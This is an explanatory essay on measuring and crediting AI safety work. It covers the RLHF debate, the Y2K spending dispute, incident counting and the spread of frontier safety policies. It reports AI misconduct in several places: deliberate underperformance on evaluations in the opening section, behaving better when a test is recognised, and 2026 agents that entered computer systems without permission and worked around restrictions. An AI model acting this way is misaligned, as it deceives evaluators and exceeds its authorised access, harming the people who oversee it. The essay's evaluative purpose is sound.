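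Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for signs of this in patterns of answers. Passing hard questions while failing easy ones is suspicious. For some of the questions only, they told models that the models were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Their statistic caught at least 80% of these cases, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of normal models. If a model is equally cautious on every question, the pattern looks normal, and the evaluator needs an earlier record of its behaviour to detect the caution. The models were also following instructions, so the method might do worse on one that changed its behaviour unprompted.

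### Did training on human feedback do more good than harm?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most disputed case of a safety method that raised capability. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Researchers worried about AI safety did much of the early work, as a step towards making AI do what people want. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT, which the bank UBS estimated had 100 million monthly users two months after launch.

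#### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he argued that the early work was valuable because researchers need basic solutions before they can make progress on harder problems. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same components. Working systems also let researchers study real failures instead of speculating about them.

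He thought the harm was small because imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, works nearly as well for commercial purposes, and because companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their profits. His "wild" guess was that all his work at OpenAI, including early language models, sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was there and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

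He also argued that avoiding RLHF would have delayed progress by much less in the long run than at first, because people would have underestimated language models for longer and then invested faster once they noticed what the models could do.

#### The reply

Oliver, a commenter on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had attracted much less attention. He estimated that ChatGPT had the effect of an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, partly because it started a race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

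The $10 billion figure sounded absurd to Christiano until he and Oliver compared definitions. Oliver was counting all AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was only 2–5% of it. Christiano was willing to accept that. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about what would have happened without RLHF and how much extra investment speeds up AI.

| | Christiano | Oliver |
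|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI would have used instead | Supervised training on good dialogues, with a very similar effect | Supervised training, with a much less marketable product |
| Whether others would have developed RLHF | Yes, sooner or later | Doubtful, since by late 2022 only OpenAI and Anthropic, which shared many of the same people, had done so |
| How much sooner ChatGPT made powerful AI arrive | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

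The last row is about ChatGPT as a whole. If RLHF deserves half, Oliver's figures imply that it brought powerful AI forward by four to eight weeks, and Christiano's imply half a week to two weeks. Christiano would give RLHF a smaller share, because he thinks ChatGPT succeeded mainly by being a free chatbot that anyone could use, at a time when few people realised how good language models had become. (Dividing the credit among everyone else who contributed to ChatGPT is a separate problem.)

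#### Would something else have worked as well?

Two similar OpenAI models come close to a natural experiment. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised learning on highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano considered the difference between them modest. But OpenAI may also have used different data for the two, and users disagreed about how much better the second one was. Average quality may also be the wrong test. One commenter guessed that RLHF matters more for preventing terrible answers, which can stop a company from launching a product, than for producing good ones.

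Microsoft's Bing Chat is weak evidence of what a careful developer could have achieved without RLHF, because too much else about it was different. Oliver cited an outside guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and called the result, with its hostile outbursts, commercially unviable. Someone else in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Bing Chat could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find.

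OpenAI could settle this part of the dispute if it still has the model underlying ChatGPT. It could train one copy on good examples and another with RLHF, spend the same amount of human effort on each, and randomly assign users to them, including some who try to provoke bad behaviour. Christiano would be right that training on good examples could substitute for RLHF if people returned to both copies about equally often and neither caused many more scandals than the other. Oliver would be right if the copy without RLHF was too erratic to sell.

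#### Would others have done it anyway?

Other companies' records might show when they would have turned to RLHF, which no experiment can show. Dated plans to use RLHF from Google or Microsoft would support Christiano if they were written before ChatGPT by teams with no ties to OpenAI's safety researchers. Oliver said he would find RLHF teams of this kind more convincing than Christiano's examples. Budgets from just before and after ChatGPT's launch would show how much investment plans changed, but not how much of the change was due to RLHF.

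Replaceability reduces the benefits of safety work as well as its harms. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* objected that if others would have done the work anyway, it made no difference, good or bad. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters a great deal. That is fair, but it applies to both the benefits and the harms. If safety researchers developed RLHF two years early, they gained up to two more years to study it, and AI companies gained up to two more years to use it.

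RLHF was worthwhile if safety researchers made better use of the head start than the companies did. Christiano conceded that much of the follow-up research he had wanted RLHF for did not work well on models the size of GPT-3, and that he had underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. This weakens his case, because researchers could have waited for larger models and spent the time on something else. He still thought the early start was worth having, but the best evidence for that would be a list of safety results that depended on it, with an estimate of how much later each would have come without it.

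## What can be learned from disasters that did not happen

Much safety work aims to stop rare disasters. When it succeeds, evaluators' records look the same as if there had never been any danger. If a town behind a flood wall stays dry for ten years, an engineer can check the river gauge to see whether the water ever rose high enough to test the wall. The equivalent for AI would be a record of how often a safeguard stopped something that would otherwise have done serious harm, but companies publish very few such records.

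### The prevented fraction

Epidemiologists express the success of a preventive measure, such as a vaccine, as the *prevented fraction*:

prevented fraction = 1 − p(with) ÷ p(without)

Here p(with) is the probability of the bad outcome with the measure in place, and p(without) is the counterfactual baseline. If safeguards cut the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 2%, the prevented fraction is 1 − 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 60%. A cut from 0.05% to 0.02% gives 60% too, so anyone deciding how much to spend on safeguards also needs to know the original risk.

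Climate scientists use nearly the same formula to judge how much global warming is to blame for an extreme event. They run a climate model many times with today's greenhouse gases and many times without the human contribution, then count how often a heatwave as bad as the real one occurs. If it occurs in 100 of 1,000 simulated summers with warming and 20 of 1,000 without, the *fraction of attributable risk* is 1 − 20 ÷ 100 = 80%. The two probabilities swap places in the formula for a safeguard because it lowers the risk instead of raising it. Climate scientists can check their model against decades of ordinary weather. Nobody has a comparable model of AI catastrophes, so the 5% and 2% above are assumptions.

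Road safety shows what frequent accidents make possible. According to Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the US road safety agency estimates that seat belts have saved over 8,900 lives a year. Crashes are common enough for researchers to compare people who wore belts with people who didn't. Once they know the prevented fraction, they can work out the number saved:

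lives saved = deaths among belt wearers × prevented fraction ÷ (1 − prevented fraction)

If seat belts halve the risk of dying in a crash, 1,000 deaths among belt wearers imply that belts saved another 1,000 lives. But if no belt wearer has died, this calculation gives zero lives saved, however good the belts are. Evaluators of measures against AI catastrophe have the same problem because no such catastrophe has happened.

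### How little a quiet year proves

Years without a catastrophe provide some evidence that safeguards work, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is 2% if the safeguards work and 5% if they do nothing. The probability of three years without a catastrophe is 0.98³ = 94% in the first case and 0.95³ = 86% in the second. The ratio is 1.1, so someone who began with even odds should now be 52% confident that the safeguards work.

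The table extends the calculation and adds a third possibility, that the danger was always tiny (0.1% a year) with or without safeguards.

| Quiet years in a row | Probability if safeguards work | If they do nothing | If the danger was always tiny | Factor favouring "work" over "do nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 86% | 99.7% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 82% | 60% | 99% | 1.4 |
| 30 | 55% | 21% | 97% | 2.5 |
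| 74 | 22% | 2% | 93% | 10 |

Reaching a factor of 10 in favor of the safeguards takes about 74 years without a catastrophe. Even if the safeguards work, there is only a 22% chance of going that long without one. A single catastrophe would count against them by a factor of 2.5, cancelling the evidence from about 29 quiet years.

The fourth column shows that every quiet year favours "the danger was always tiny" over "the safeguards work", by a factor of about four after 74 such years. Supporters of safety work who point to a calm record are therefore citing evidence that fits the sceptics' view better. But three quiet years are weak evidence for the sceptics too, since they would still occur 5% of the time if the yearly risk were 63%.

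These calculations also assume that the risk stays constant. AI models become more capable every year, so the years without a disaster so far are mostly evidence about weaker models.

### The year-2000 problem

Many computers in the 1990s stored years as two digits, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments feared that power, banking and transport would fail together on 1 January 2000. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites a Commerce Department estimate of about $100 billion for American spending on repairs and preparation, and a Newsweek journalist's estimate of $500 billion worldwide.

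Very little then went wrong. Of the failures, 80% were insignificant and 4% caused significant interruptions to services, according to *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001), which reports from a conference of programme managers that January.

#### Was Italy an untreated case?

The sceptics' main argument relies on a comparison group. In September 1999 a Senate panel had named Italy, China and Russia among the countries where it feared breakdowns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Italy had started late and done little, but neither it nor the many small firms that had ignored the problem had serious trouble. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, concluded that most of the money was wasted, and that organisations should have waited for faults to appear in most systems and then fixed them.

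Umpleby's account weakens the comparison. When Italy's newly appointed coordinator checked with the main utilities, they told him that the problem had already been fixed. Multinational companies had been working with them for some time, and apparently nobody had told the government. Latecomers also benefited from other people's work. According to Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, repairs cost one or two dollars per line of code in 1996, but automated tools eventually cut that to a few pennies. Italy was therefore a partly treated case, and such spillover makes the repairs look less useful than they were.

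Quiggin reasonably replies that if Italy could rely on work done elsewhere, perhaps Australia should have done the same instead of spending an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars. The worldwide effort probably prevented a lot of damage compared with making no repairs anywhere, but much of the additional spending may have achieved little compared with repairing critical systems and fixing the rest as they failed. The two sides often misunderstand each other because they have different alternatives in mind.

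#### Testing the machines themselves

Engineers could also set an unrepaired computer's clock to the last minutes of 1999 and watch what happened, which comes close to observing Y(without) directly. When a Swedish nuclear utility tried this in 1998, the computers shut the reactor down. Chrysler tried it at an assembly plant, and the security system let nobody in or out.

Larger batches of tests were more reassuring. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found date faults in about three. For chips built into other equipment, the Senate Special Committee reports that the projected failure rate fell from 2–3% early on to 0.001% by the end of 1999. One oil company had more than 40,000 of these chips on its offshore platforms, so it could expect 800 to 1,200 failures at the early rate and probably none at the later one.

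Rare faults can still be expensive. BP's exploration business told its consultants that finding one error on its platforms justified the entire programme. Waiting for failures is also a poor way to find faults when nobody notices the failures. Thomas describes hospital software that miscalculated women's dates of birth from January 2000. As a result, more than 150 pregnant women got wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. Nobody noticed the error until a health visitor saw an unusual number of affected babies.

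#### Why the argument continues

Stephen Horn, who chaired a congressional subcommittee on Y2K, argued that private spending on the problem proved the money was well spent, because company boards would not have allowed waste on that scale (Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000)). But managers risked lawsuits and blame if they did too little, and could credit the calm to their own efforts even if they did too much. Auditors wanted assurances before approving company accounts, and some suppliers refused to certify equipment that had never contained a clock. The spending therefore shows that boards were worried about being caught unprepared, but it is weaker evidence than Horn supposed that the money was well spent.

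Both sides also had reputations at stake. Thomas had led international work on the problem at the consultancy Deloitte, and Quiggin had predicted in print that little would happen. The Senate Special Committee was judging an effort it had helped promote. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* found in 2009 that no official or academic body had since investigated whether the money was well spent. Quiggin wrote in *Y2K*, 25 years after the event, that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

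A cheap experiment could have settled part of the dispute. Each large organisation could have left a random sample of its low-risk systems unrepaired, then compared their failures and repair costs with those of the rest. This would not have shown whether power stations needed the work, but the dispute was never mainly about power stations.

### Near misses and tests of safeguards

When disasters are too rare to count, evaluators can count the more common events that precede them. A *near miss* is an event that would have become a disaster if one more thing had gone wrong. If near misses become disasters only rarely:

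yearly chance of catastrophe ≈ near misses a year × chance that each becomes a catastrophe

Suppose there are an average of 20 near misses a year without safeguards, and each has a one-in-400 chance of becoming a catastrophe. The yearly risk of catastrophe is then about 5%. If safeguards reduce the average to eight, the risk falls to about 2%. An evaluator can detect this change much faster by counting near misses than by counting catastrophes. If near misses occur independently, a year with eight of them is about 100 times as likely when the average is eight as when it is 20. A year without a catastrophe is only 1.03 times as likely with the safeguards as without them.

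This shortcut assumes that the one-in-400 chance stays the same. A monitor that catches clumsy misbehaviour but misses the well-hidden kind could cut near misses by more than half while barely reducing the risk. The one-in-400 figure is also a judgement, because nobody has seen enough catastrophes to measure it.

Evaluators can learn even faster by testing the safeguards directly, which takes days instead of decades. They give an AI agent the same tasks with and without a safeguard and count how often it does something forbidden. If that happens in 50 of 1,000 runs without the safeguard and 20 of 1,000 with it, the prevented fraction is again 60%, with a 95% interval from about 33% to 76%. Climate scientists use the same method, but on a simulated system rather than a real one.

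Tests also catch misbehaviour before it affects anyone outside the laboratory. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions in its tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*). But a clean result is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Even if nothing goes wrong in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day would have 3,000 failures daily.

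### What changes an incident count

Incidents in ordinary use are harder to interpret than test results, because the number on record depends on three things:

recorded incidents = tasks × true rate per task × share found and reported

Suppose that, from one year to the next, the use of AI agents quadruples, better safeguards halve the incident rate, and a new law makes companies look harder for incidents and report the ones they find.

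| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 10 million | 40 million |
| True incidents per million tasks | 4 | 2 |
| True incidents | 40 | 80 |
| Share found and reported | 25% | 75% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 60 |
| Recorded incidents per million tasks | 1 | 1.5 |

The recorded count rises sixfold. Dividing it by use removes most of the increase, but the recorded rate still rises by half, even though the true rate has fallen by half. The rate is the right figure for judging the safeguards. The public still faces twice as many incidents as before, however, and that total is the right measure of how much harm AI does.

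The measured trend also depends on the unit. If agents take on tasks that last twice as long, incidents per task could double while incidents per hour of work stay the same.

Reporting rules can also lower a count. The American centre that monitored the year-2000 changeover recorded only failures above a set threshold, and Umpleby notes that very few failures reached it because staff fixed most of them quickly. If an AI law exempted incidents that a company contained within an hour, the reported count would fall as companies got faster at containing them, even if their agents misbehaved more often.

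Voluntary reporting can miss events that are already public. 32 countries reported no incidents on the official international website for the Y2K changeover, although reliable news services had described many in those countries. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate Special Committee, thought many people abroad had kept quiet out of embarrassment (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*).

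### The agent incidents of 2026

By October 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had all acknowledged that their models had entered real computer systems without permission during research or testing, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. OpenAI's agents had worked around restrictions, while the other three companies blamed test environments wrongly left connected to the internet. Several counts of such behaviour existed.

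| Source of the count | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unauthorised access during security tests | 4 |
| OpenAI's public list | Incidents it chose to describe | 19 |
| METR's database, by May | Agents clearly acting against their users' intent | 44 |
| OpenAI's notifications, by late September | Outside organisations it had contacted | more than 100 |
| Reviews by OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers | Episodes under investigation | tens of thousands |

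The METR figure comes from Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*, and the last row comes from an Axios report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The counts measure different things, so readers cannot use them to rank the companies or combine them into a trend. OpenAI told ITPro that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*).

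#### Better detection

Late detection clearly explains much of the autumn's surge in disclosures. Most of the 19 incidents on OpenAI's list happened in May or June, but the company identified or published them months later, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. A chart of the incidents by disclosure date would show a wave in September and October, months after the actual peak.

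People could also misread that earlier peak. Reviewers have had less time to find incidents from recent months, so the latest figures are nearly always too low. If a company usually finds 30% of its incidents within a month and has found six from September so far, it should expect about 20 in the end. Anyone who credits new safeguards with a fall since June has to correct for this delay and for OpenAI's training pauses, when fewer agents were running.

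Counting only the most serious incidents may not solve the problem of uneven reporting for AI agents. Evaluators in many fields use this method because serious cases are hard to miss. Road deaths, for example, are a more reliable measure than minor injuries. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI took months to discover and disclose two incidents it rated critical.

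Reviewers often use AI to search the records, and it can miss things. Anthropic found its first three incidents by scanning 141,000 transcripts, and it discovered the fourth only while collecting material for METR. A company can estimate how much it is missing by having two teams search the same records independently:

estimated total = found by team 1 × found by team 2 ÷ found by both

If one team finds 30 incidents, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. Together the teams have found 36, so about four remain undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if both teams miss the same well-hidden cases, which is likely if they rely on similar AI models.

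#### More use or more danger?

Companies have not published the figures needed to tell whether AI agents are becoming more dangerous or are just being used more. OpenAI's list doesn't include how many tasks its agents carried out each month, so a rise in entries from spring to summer could be due to more agents working for longer.

Anthropic's scan gives a rough rate of 2.8 incidents per 100,000 transcripts (four in 141,000), assuming the fourth incident came from the same set of records. With so few incidents, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 7.3. The transcripts came from security tests in which the models were supposed to attack targets, so the rate in ordinary use could be very different.

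One confirmed incident is still enough to refute the claim that agents would never break out of their restrictions without being told to, even after correcting for changes in use and detection. But we don't know whether the risk per task rose during 2026.

To find out, companies could run one detection method over random samples of their records from every month, including the months before anyone was looking for misconduct, and publish the number of tasks in each sample. At Anthropic's rate of serious misconduct, a company would need to check about 1.6 million transcripts from before a new safeguard and as many from after to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had halved. Counting milder misconduct, which is more common, would require fewer transcripts, but the company would then have to show that a safeguard that reduces mild misconduct also reduces serious misconduct.

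## Dividing credit among several causes

Suppose a state passes an AI safety law, and evaluators agree that the law would not have passed if nobody had campaigned for it. Three advocacy groups, a senator and a newspaper all claim credit. *Attribution* means saying how much of a difference from the baseline is due to a particular cause or actor. It requires more counterfactuals than measuring the difference, because each claim depends on what the other claimants would have achieved without the one making it.

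### The but-for test

Lawyers usually begin with the *but-for test*, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal and tort law. An evaluator can use the test to measure an actor's credit by subtracting the value of the world without the actor from the value of the world with them.

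These credits often don't add up to the total benefit. *Shapley values* (Nuño Sempere, 2019) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit. If either had kept the money, the project would have produced nothing, so each gets credit for all 15 units, and the credits add up to 200% of the benefit.

When either of two actors would have been enough to cause an outcome, their counterfactual credits add up to zero. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so if one of them hadn't, we would still have it from the other. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) describes two members of a firing squad who hit a man at the same moment, and neither shot passes the but-for test because either bullet would have killed him.

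Courts set the test aside in such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold both people liable if each culpably did enough to cause the harm. When both people instead failed to act, courts mostly hold neither liable. If two companies each neglected a duty to check a model, and either failure alone was enough to cause an accident, a court that followed this pattern might hold neither company liable.

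A court can hold each of several wrongdoers responsible for all of a harm, because it is deciding whether a particular person should answer for it. But a funder rewarding five groups from a fixed budget has to divide the money so that their shares add up to no more than 100%.

### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value* divides a joint result by averaging each actor's added contribution over all orders of joining. For an actor i, it is:

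Shapley value of i = (1 ÷ n!) × sum over all orders of [v(P and i) − v(P)]

Here n is the number of actors, and n! is the number of orders in which they could join. P is the group that joined before i in a given order, and v is the value a group would produce on its own.

Suppose a law passes if advocate A and at least one of B and C act, and all three do. Passing the law is worth 1, and failing to pass it is worth 0. The advocates can join in 3! = 6 orders, and in each order the credit goes to the one who completes a group that can pass the law.

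| Order of joining | Who makes the law pass |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A's Shapley value is two-thirds, and B and C get one-sixth each. The but-for credits are 1 for A and 0 for B and C, since the law would still have passed if only B or only C had been absent. Those zeros understate B and C's contribution, because A would have failed if both had been absent.

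Sempere finds the same split when an organisation has one job to fill and two suitable applicants. With n equally good applicants, the organisation gets n/(n + 1) of the credit, so with nine it gets 90% and each applicant gets about 1%. Someone who takes a popular job in AI safety should therefore claim little credit for what the job achieves.

He favors the Shapley value because the shares always add up to the total, actors who contribute equally get equal shares, and someone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. It is the only formula that has these properties and lets credits from separate projects be added. It can also divide blame for harm. If ten people each release a copy of the language model GPT-2 and the first release does all the damage, nobody is to blame under the but-for test, while each person gets a tenth of the blame under the Shapley value.

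### Choosing what to do next

Sempere also argued that people would make better decisions if they tried to maximise their Shapley value. For example, twenty people might have to choose between a joint project worth 100 that needs all of them and solo projects worth 10 each. Each person's but-for credit is 100 for the joint project and 10 for a solo project, so people who compare but-for credits join the group and produce 100 in total instead of 200. Each person's Shapley value is 5 for the joint project and 10 for a solo project, so people who maximise it choose the solo projects.

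But this assumes that everyone is still deciding. If the other nineteen can no longer change their plans, the last person who leaves for a solo project destroys 100 and creates 10. *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who made this objection using the example of Alice and Bob. Ord supposes that Bob has already paid his $1,000. Alice can complete the joint project and create 15 units, or fund something else and create 10. Her Shapley values for these options are 7.5 and 10, so a simple application of the rule would lead her to choose the second and make the world worse. Ord suggests treating a choice that others have already made as part of the environment. Alice is then the only actor left, and her Shapley value for the joint project equals her marginal effect of 15.

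Sempere answers that donors who reason like this are easy to exploit. If Bob knows that Alice will always complete a half-funded project, he can commit early to his favourite and leave her to fund the rest. This is a real concern for a large funder of AI safety work, because smaller donors can learn its habits. But the funder can allow for it by estimating how today's grant will change what other donors do next year. That change is still a marginal effect, measured over a longer period, and someone choosing a next action needs to know it.

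The Shapley value avoids a mistake that simpler ways of sharing credit make. Philosophy Now retells a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which four people are all needed to save 100 miners, but one of them could instead save 50 people elsewhere. If the four divide the credit equally, that rescuer gets credit for 25 lives by staying and 50 by leaving, so the rescuer leaves and the miners die. The Shapley value takes account of the rescuer's other option and averages what the rescuer adds over every order in which the four could join. In three-quarters of the orders, the rescuer joins before the group is complete and adds the 50 they could save alone, and in the rest they join last and add 100. The average is 62.5, which is more than the 50 for leaving, so the rescuer should stay.

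#### Who counts as an actor?

The shares also depend on how an evaluator groups people. If advocate A splits into two offices, both necessary for the law, their combined share rises from 67% to 83%, although they do the same work. Sempere points out this incentive to split. B and C, who can replace each other, have the opposite incentive, since merging would raise their combined share from a third to a half.

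Effort doesn't affect each person's share of the credit either. In one of Sempere's examples, Peter Parasite hears about a worthwhile project and calls Anna Altruist, who supplies all the money and labour. If both were necessary, each gets half the credit. Similarly, someone whose only contribution to a safety law was to introduce a senator to an expert could claim as much credit as the person who spent two years drafting it.

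The calculation also needs a value for every possible group of actors. With three actors there are eight groups, including the empty one, and with 20 there are about a million. All but one of these groups describe situations that never happened, so a precise Shapley value for a real law would rest on far more guesses than the but-for test requires. An evaluator can usually defend at most a rough division of credit among a few main actors.

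### Probability of necessity

The discussion so far has assumed that we know what would have happened without each actor. In practice, an evaluator may only be able to say that the outcome would have been less likely. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the supposed cause, given that both occurred.

Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, illustrate it with a hypothetical simulation of online discussions. Without a bot that responds to the first uncivil message, 30% of discussions turn into severe harassment. With the bot, 8% do. The probability that the bot's absence was necessary for the harassment is:

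1 − p(without the cause) ÷ p(with the cause) = 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.30 = 73%

Of every 30 discussions that turn nasty without the bot, eight would also have turned nasty with it and the other 22 (73%) would not. Climate scientists use the same formula for heatwaves. It assumes no confounding and that the bot never makes a discussion worse. If the bot does sometimes make one worse, 73% is a lower bound.

To apply the formula to a campaign for a real law, researchers would have to use similar states or forecasts to estimate how likely the law was to pass without the campaign.

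### Replaceability

Another complication is that someone else might have done the same thing later, in which case the effect of the effort is the time gained. This possibility was part of the argument over human-feedback training, and it applies to almost any law or research result.

Suppose a campaign wins a law that takes effect in January 2027 and prevents five serious incidents a year. Without the campaign, another group would have won the same law two years later. By January 2047 the law will have prevented 100 incidents, but only ten of them, those in 2027 and 2028, would have happened without the campaign.

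Usually nobody knows whether a replacement would have come. If there was a 70% chance of the same law two years later and a 30% chance of no law before 2047, the expected gain is:

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.4 years

The 7.4 years correspond to 37 incidents, and six of those years come from the 30% chance that nobody else would have succeeded. An evaluator should therefore put more work into estimating that chance than into deciding whether the delay would have been two years or three.

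The later law might also have been better. If it would have prevented eight incidents a year, and the early law removed the pressure to pass it, the campaign has prevented a net ten incidents by January 2029, but that total then falls by three a year. From about May 2032, the state would have had fewer incidents overall if it had waited.

Credit also depends on what the replacement does instead. Sempere describes a charity that spends $1 million on bed nets. Without the charity, the British aid department would have spent $500,000 on nets, but it now spends that money on something half as useful. The charity's effect is 1,000,000 − 500,000 + 250,000, or $750,000 worth of nets. In the same way, a campaign that wins a law early can claim some credit for what the rival group achieves with the two years this frees up.

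The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that courts hold a person liable for causing a harm even if someone else's act was about to cause the same harm. By that standard, a campaigner may be right to say "we caused this law" even if it would have passed two years later without the campaign.

### Process tracing

All of these calculations need an account of who influenced whom. Political scientists often build one by *process tracing*, which means testing rival explanations of a single case against documents, interviews and the order of events.

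Two of the standard tests in process tracing are the *hoop test* and the *smoking gun test*. A hoop test looks for evidence that would almost certainly exist if an explanation were true. If the evidence is missing, the explanation is probably wrong, but finding it proves little because other explanations might produce it too. A smoking gun test looks for evidence that would be very unlikely under any other explanation. Finding it is nearly conclusive, but failing to find it means little because most true explanations don't produce such evidence.

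The difference is easy to see with invented probabilities. Suppose an evaluator begins with 50% confidence in an explanation.

| | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence if found | Confidence if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun test | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

The last column assumes that the evaluator would have found the evidence if it existed. AI companies keep most of their internal discussions secret, so failing to find a memo often shows only that outsiders have no access to it.

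### How company safety policies spread

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first *frontier safety policy*, a document in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what precautions it will take if a model has them. By spring 2025 about a dozen companies had one. Some later weakened theirs, but the question here is why the companies adopted them.

| Date | Event |
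|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| October 2023 | Leading companies describe their safety practices at the British government's request, and OpenAI says it is writing a policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
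| 21 May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025 |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI publish theirs, xAI's as a draft |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53, which makes large developers publish one |

#### Imitation

If other companies copied Anthropic's policy, theirs should have come later and should resemble it. Their policies did come later, and most of them also link stronger safeguards to capability thresholds. Passing this "hoop test" is necessary to show copying but not sufficient, because the companies could also have drawn on a common source. METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting policies of this kind and had advised Anthropic on its policy, and in October 2023 the British government recommended similar policies to all the leading developers.

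Only five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI announced that it was writing one. OpenAI may have been reacting to a competitor, or it may just as easily have started before September and Anthropic finished first. Dated drafts from inside OpenAI would show which happened. A message from an executive saying "Anthropic has one, so we need one" would be almost conclusive evidence that OpenAI was reacting to Anthropic.

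#### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul promise can't have caused Anthropic's policy or OpenAI's, because both came out months before it. Google DeepMind's came out four days before, so the approaching summit could have determined when it was released, although the company must have written most of it earlier.

The promise explains the group of February 2025 much better than Anthropic's example does. Four large companies with different business models published within about a week of each other, just before or during the summit that was their deadline. That timing would be a remarkable coincidence if each had been following Anthropic's example at its own pace, and it is the strongest evidence in the public record that the promise had an effect. But the promise was not enough by itself, because several other signatories missed the deadline.

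#### Staff pressure

Employees who worried about catastrophic risk may well have pushed for these policies, especially at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where many such people worked. The best-known public protests came too late to explain OpenAI's policy. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its safety research, criticised the company's priorities when he resigned in May 2024, five months after it published the Preparedness Framework. Employees may have applied pressure privately before then, and outsiders have little chance of ruling this out. Employee pressure is a less convincing explanation for the policies at Amazon and Microsoft, which had seen no comparable public dispute over catastrophic risk.

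#### Regulation

SB 53 did not compel any of the companies in the table to publish their policies, because they had all done so before it became law. Expected regulation could still have influenced them. In early 2024, the European Union was finishing its AI Act and Californian legislators were debating an earlier safety bill, so a company might reasonably have signed a voluntary commitment in the hope of avoiding stricter rules. Expected regulation would then be a cause of the Seoul commitments, and only indirectly a cause of the policies.

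#### Sharing the credit

Imitation and the Seoul promise are probably complementary explanations. The promise was to set thresholds and matching safeguards, much as Anthropic's policy did, so the governments that organised the summit seem to have adopted an existing format. The deadline then explains when the February group published, and the influence of Anthropic and METR explains much of the documents' form. If imitation and the promise were both necessary for that group's policies, each passes the but-for test and could be credited with the whole result. Dividing the credit equally would be a reasonable first guess.

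Replaceability reduces the effect of the Seoul promise, because SB 53 would have required the companies it covers to publish from January 2026 anyway. The promise therefore brought publication forward by about 11 months. But legislators may have found it easier to require a document that the main companies were already publishing. If SB 53 would have failed or arrived years later without the voluntary policies, the promise brought publication forward by much more than 11 months.

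### Did the AI safety movement speed up AI?

The largest dispute about credit is over the AI safety movement, the loose network of researchers, writers and donors who have warned since the 2000s that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Some people inside the movement fear that it helped start the AI race it wanted to prevent.

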